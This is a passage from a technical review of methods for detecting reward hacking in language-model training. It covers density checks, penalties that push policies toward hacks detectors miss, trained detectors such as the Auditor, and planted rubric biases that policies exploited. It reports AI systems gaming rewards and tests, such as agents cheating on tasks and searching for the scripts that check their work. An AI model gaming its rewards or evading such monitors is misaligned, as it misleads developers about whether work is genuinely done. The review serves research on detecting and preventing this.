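Every detector fell below 0.6 on at least one task, and none was best on every task. For the pandemic policies, a detector that used the range was useful, while one that used the mean was nearly useless. The larger pandemic policies imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which may have produced a large difference for a short time. A mean would dilute that difference and a range would keep it. But a developer who didn't already know the hack would have had no basis for choosing the range.

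The samples were also very small. With seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, there are only 21 pairs to rank, so ranking one pair differently changes AUROC by nearly five percentage points. All three detectors had a best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.824 on that task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward relative to the others, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, so the task was probably easier than a real one.

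Like a density check on text, the method can flag improvement as hacking. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a better policy must act differently somewhere, and every difference makes it look more suspicious.

### What a penalty selects for

Pan and colleagues suggested adding an anomaly detector to the training objective, but warned that the policy would then optimise against it, so the detector would have to be adversarially robust.

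Suppose a policy could learn either of two hacks. One earns a reward of 8 and has an unfamiliarity of 40, while the other earns 5 and has an unfamiliarity of 2. Training favours the first hack if there is no penalty. A penalty of 0.1 per unit of unfamiliarity lowers the first hack's reward to 4 and the second's to 4.8, so training then favours the second. The penalty has removed the unfamiliar hack, but the policy now uses one that the detector does not flag.

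Training against the detector can also make a pass uninformative. If 100 of 1,000 high-reward outputs are hacks, and the detector flags 90 of the hacks and 45 of the 900 good outputs, then 865 outputs pass, of which 10 are hacks. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a hack from 10% to 1.2%. If training then replaces the strange hacks with the same number of ordinary-looking ones, which the detector flags at the same rate as good outputs, 95 hacks and 855 good outputs pass. The chance of a hack after a pass is then 10%, the same as before the check.

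Parts of this process occur in real training runs. Runs that penalised unfamiliar tokens, or distance in InfoRM's latent space, produced few of the penalised outputs, but that alone doesn't show that hacking had stopped. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to both earn reward and evade their detector. When the policy's outputs began to pass the detector, they updated it and stored the outputs it missed for further training.

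A developer can use a second detector only for evaluation. This helps to the extent that the two detectors make different mistakes. If both measure distance from the data in similar latent spaces, a policy that has learned to stay close to the data in one space will probably be close in the other.

### Detectors trained on hacks

A detector trained on examples of ordinary-looking hacks may recognise them when a density check can't. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's last internal layer to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

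Its examples of hacks come from the Hacker, a policy trained to exploit the reward model. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so the team needed a way to pick out the hacks. For each prompt, they took the direction in the layer's activations that leads from the rejected response to the preferred one. They then scored each of the Hacker's responses by

S = (1 − C) × G,

where C is the cosine between that direction and the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's. G measures how far the Hacker's reward exceeds that of the preferred response, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected ones. A response with G = 3 has an S of 0.3 if C is 0.9, and 2.4 if C is 0.2. The method uses responses with high S as examples of hacks. In tests, this selection gave an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 when the team used G alone and 0.74 when they used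 all the Hacker's responses.

Beigi and colleagues took their examples of genuine responses from the preferred responses in the human comparisons, after checking them against a ground-truth measure for each task. Without this check, sycophantic answers that labellers preferred would train the Auditor to classify sycophancy as genuine quality. The method therefore needs a ground-truth measure as well as preference data.

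One test compared 500 genuine responses with 500 hacks, all with high rewards. The reward model's average scores for the two groups were almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the hacks. This gap may overstate the Auditor's ability, since the genuine responses came from the set that supplied its training examples. The hacks presumably came from a policy, so the Auditor could have separated the two groups partly by their source.

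The reported error rates are also hard to reconcile with the AUROC. For code gaming, the Auditor flagged 5.6% of genuine responses and missed 5.2% of hacks. A detector with those error rates has an AUROC of at least 0.944 × 0.948, or 0.89, but the reported AUROC is 0.84, so the two results must come from different test data.

Policy training multiplies the reward by the Auditor's confidence raised to a power γ and keeps the usual KL penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy fell to 36.4% with a helpfulness score of 78.6, and code gaming fell to 18.4% while the share of held-out tests passed rose to 38.4%. These results beat every method in the earlier table, except that the helpfulness score was slightly below plain PPO's.

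The best value of γ was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code gaming. Above that, hacking continued to fall, but good behaviour also declined. At γ = 2, a genuine response with the average confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while a hack with the average confidence of 0.21 keeps 4%. At γ = 4, the hack keeps almost nothing, but the genuine response keeps only 63%. Among good answers, unusual ones would lose the most. At γ = 2, an excellent answer with a reward of 1.0 and an Auditor confidence of 0.6 keeps 0.36, while a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95 keeps 0.45, so training would favour the mediocre answer.

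In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) built a detector for agents that work through a computer terminal. They trained a network of 14 million parameters to map the record of a whole run to a point on a sphere. The distance between two points was meant to reflect how much the runs differed on three labels: whether the agent earned a reward, whether it hacked, and whether someone had told it to hack. A simple classifier on those points separated hacks from clean runs with an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. By their rough estimate, the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much per run as asking a large language model.

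The detector depended heavily on what the agents wrote about their work. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text and left only the commands and their output, the AUROC fell to 0.621. A new network trained without the text reached 0.763 and caught 23% of hacks at the same false positive rate. It did best when an agent had searched for the scripts that check its work. The hacks it missed were mostly listing, reading and searching files, which looked the same as legitimate work.

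Commands contain more evidence than the small network found. Large language models reading runs without the agents' text reached an AUROC of 0.917 on a similar test. The main result may also be flawed, because a language model had rewritten the agent's messages in every hack to remove explicit references to hacking, and the descriptions of the clean runs mention no such rewriting. The small network might have learned to recognise the rewriting, which would also explain part of the drop when the text was removed.

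### Hacks that the detector has not seen

A density check needs no examples of hacks, so a fair comparison with trained detectors uses hacks unlike the ones they were trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on sycophancy and tested it on length bias, or the reverse, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

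They also report that training with an Auditor that had seen only sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. The KL penalty may account for all of this reduction, because an ordinary KL penalty reduced code gaming to 47.9% in Llama-2-7B, whose starting rates match those in this experiment. The transfer from sycophancy to length seems more likely to be real, because training with the same Auditor reduced the average length from 347 tokens to 178, compared with 271 under the KL penalty.

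The RH-Detect benchmark of Quan and colleagues allows a broader test because it combines examples from many sources. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to label hacks, each time holding out one of six sources for testing. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 before fine-tuning to 0.895 after. AUROC rose on five sources, by as much as 0.239, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, which contains short language and coding tasks with an exploitable metric. Fine-tuning also greatly increased the model's confidence in some of its wrong labels.

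Transfer failed completely between the benchmark's two formats, free-form responses and multiple-choice questions. Only the multiple-choice set covers sycophancy.

| Training | AUROC on free-form responses | AUROC on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.492 | 0.999 |

A developer who tested the detector only on the training format would think it was nearly perfect, even though it had become worse than the untrained model on the other format.

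Trained detectors can therefore also miss new hacks, since a hack can look ordinary and still be unlike any of their training examples. None of these experiments tested a density check as a detector on the same hacks, so they don't show which approach would catch more new ones. Used together, the density check could catch strange outputs and the trained detector could catch known hacks in ordinary text.

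### Rewards without preference data

Many policies now train on rewards that are not learned from human comparisons. For code, the reward may depend on whether a program passes a set of tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model may score each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

These rewards weaken or remove the main reason for a density check, which is that a learned reward model is less reliable far from its training pairs. A test suite has no training pairs and applies the same tests to a bizarre program as to a familiar one. It fails when the tests don't cover what the task requires, and a program can then pass with a few ordinary lines that return the expected outputs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (December 2026), the share of runs in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in which an agent cheated on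 ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A developer can still use the starting model or a set of trusted runs as the reference. The check then shows that the policy's behaviour has changed, but not that the reward has become less reliable. The change can also be small, since the rise in code gaming from 3.8% to 56.9% on Llama-3.1-8B could take a KL divergence of as little as 1.2 nats. A second set of tests that the policy never sees would measure the gaming more directly, because a program that hardcodes the answers to the first set should fail the second.

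Density checks are less clearly useful for rubrics. The language model that applies the rubric is a trained network, and it may judge unfamiliar responses badly. But its training data are usually vast and unpublished, so a developer can't easily tell which responses are unfamiliar to it. Its known biases, such as a bias toward long or flattering responses, also involve common kinds of text.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases of this kind to see which ones a policy would exploit. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained a particular set of words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise of itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and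 one for healthcare questions.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On the healthcare benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Hacking started earliest when responses with the feature were about as likely to be good as responses without it. On the instruction dataset, responses with the favoured words had 1.09 times the odds of success of other responses early in training, and hacking started at step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53 and hacking started at step 478. The team suggests that training on the real task reinforces a feature that often appears in successful responses and discourages one that appears in failures. With only six runs, other explanations are possible, including differences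 in how common each feature was at the start.

In the two remaining runs, with blessings on the instruction dataset and the special format on the healthcare dataset, the policy never exploited the bias. The team hypothesizes that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover in the time available. If so, the policy missed the two shortcuts that a density check would have been most likely to flag.
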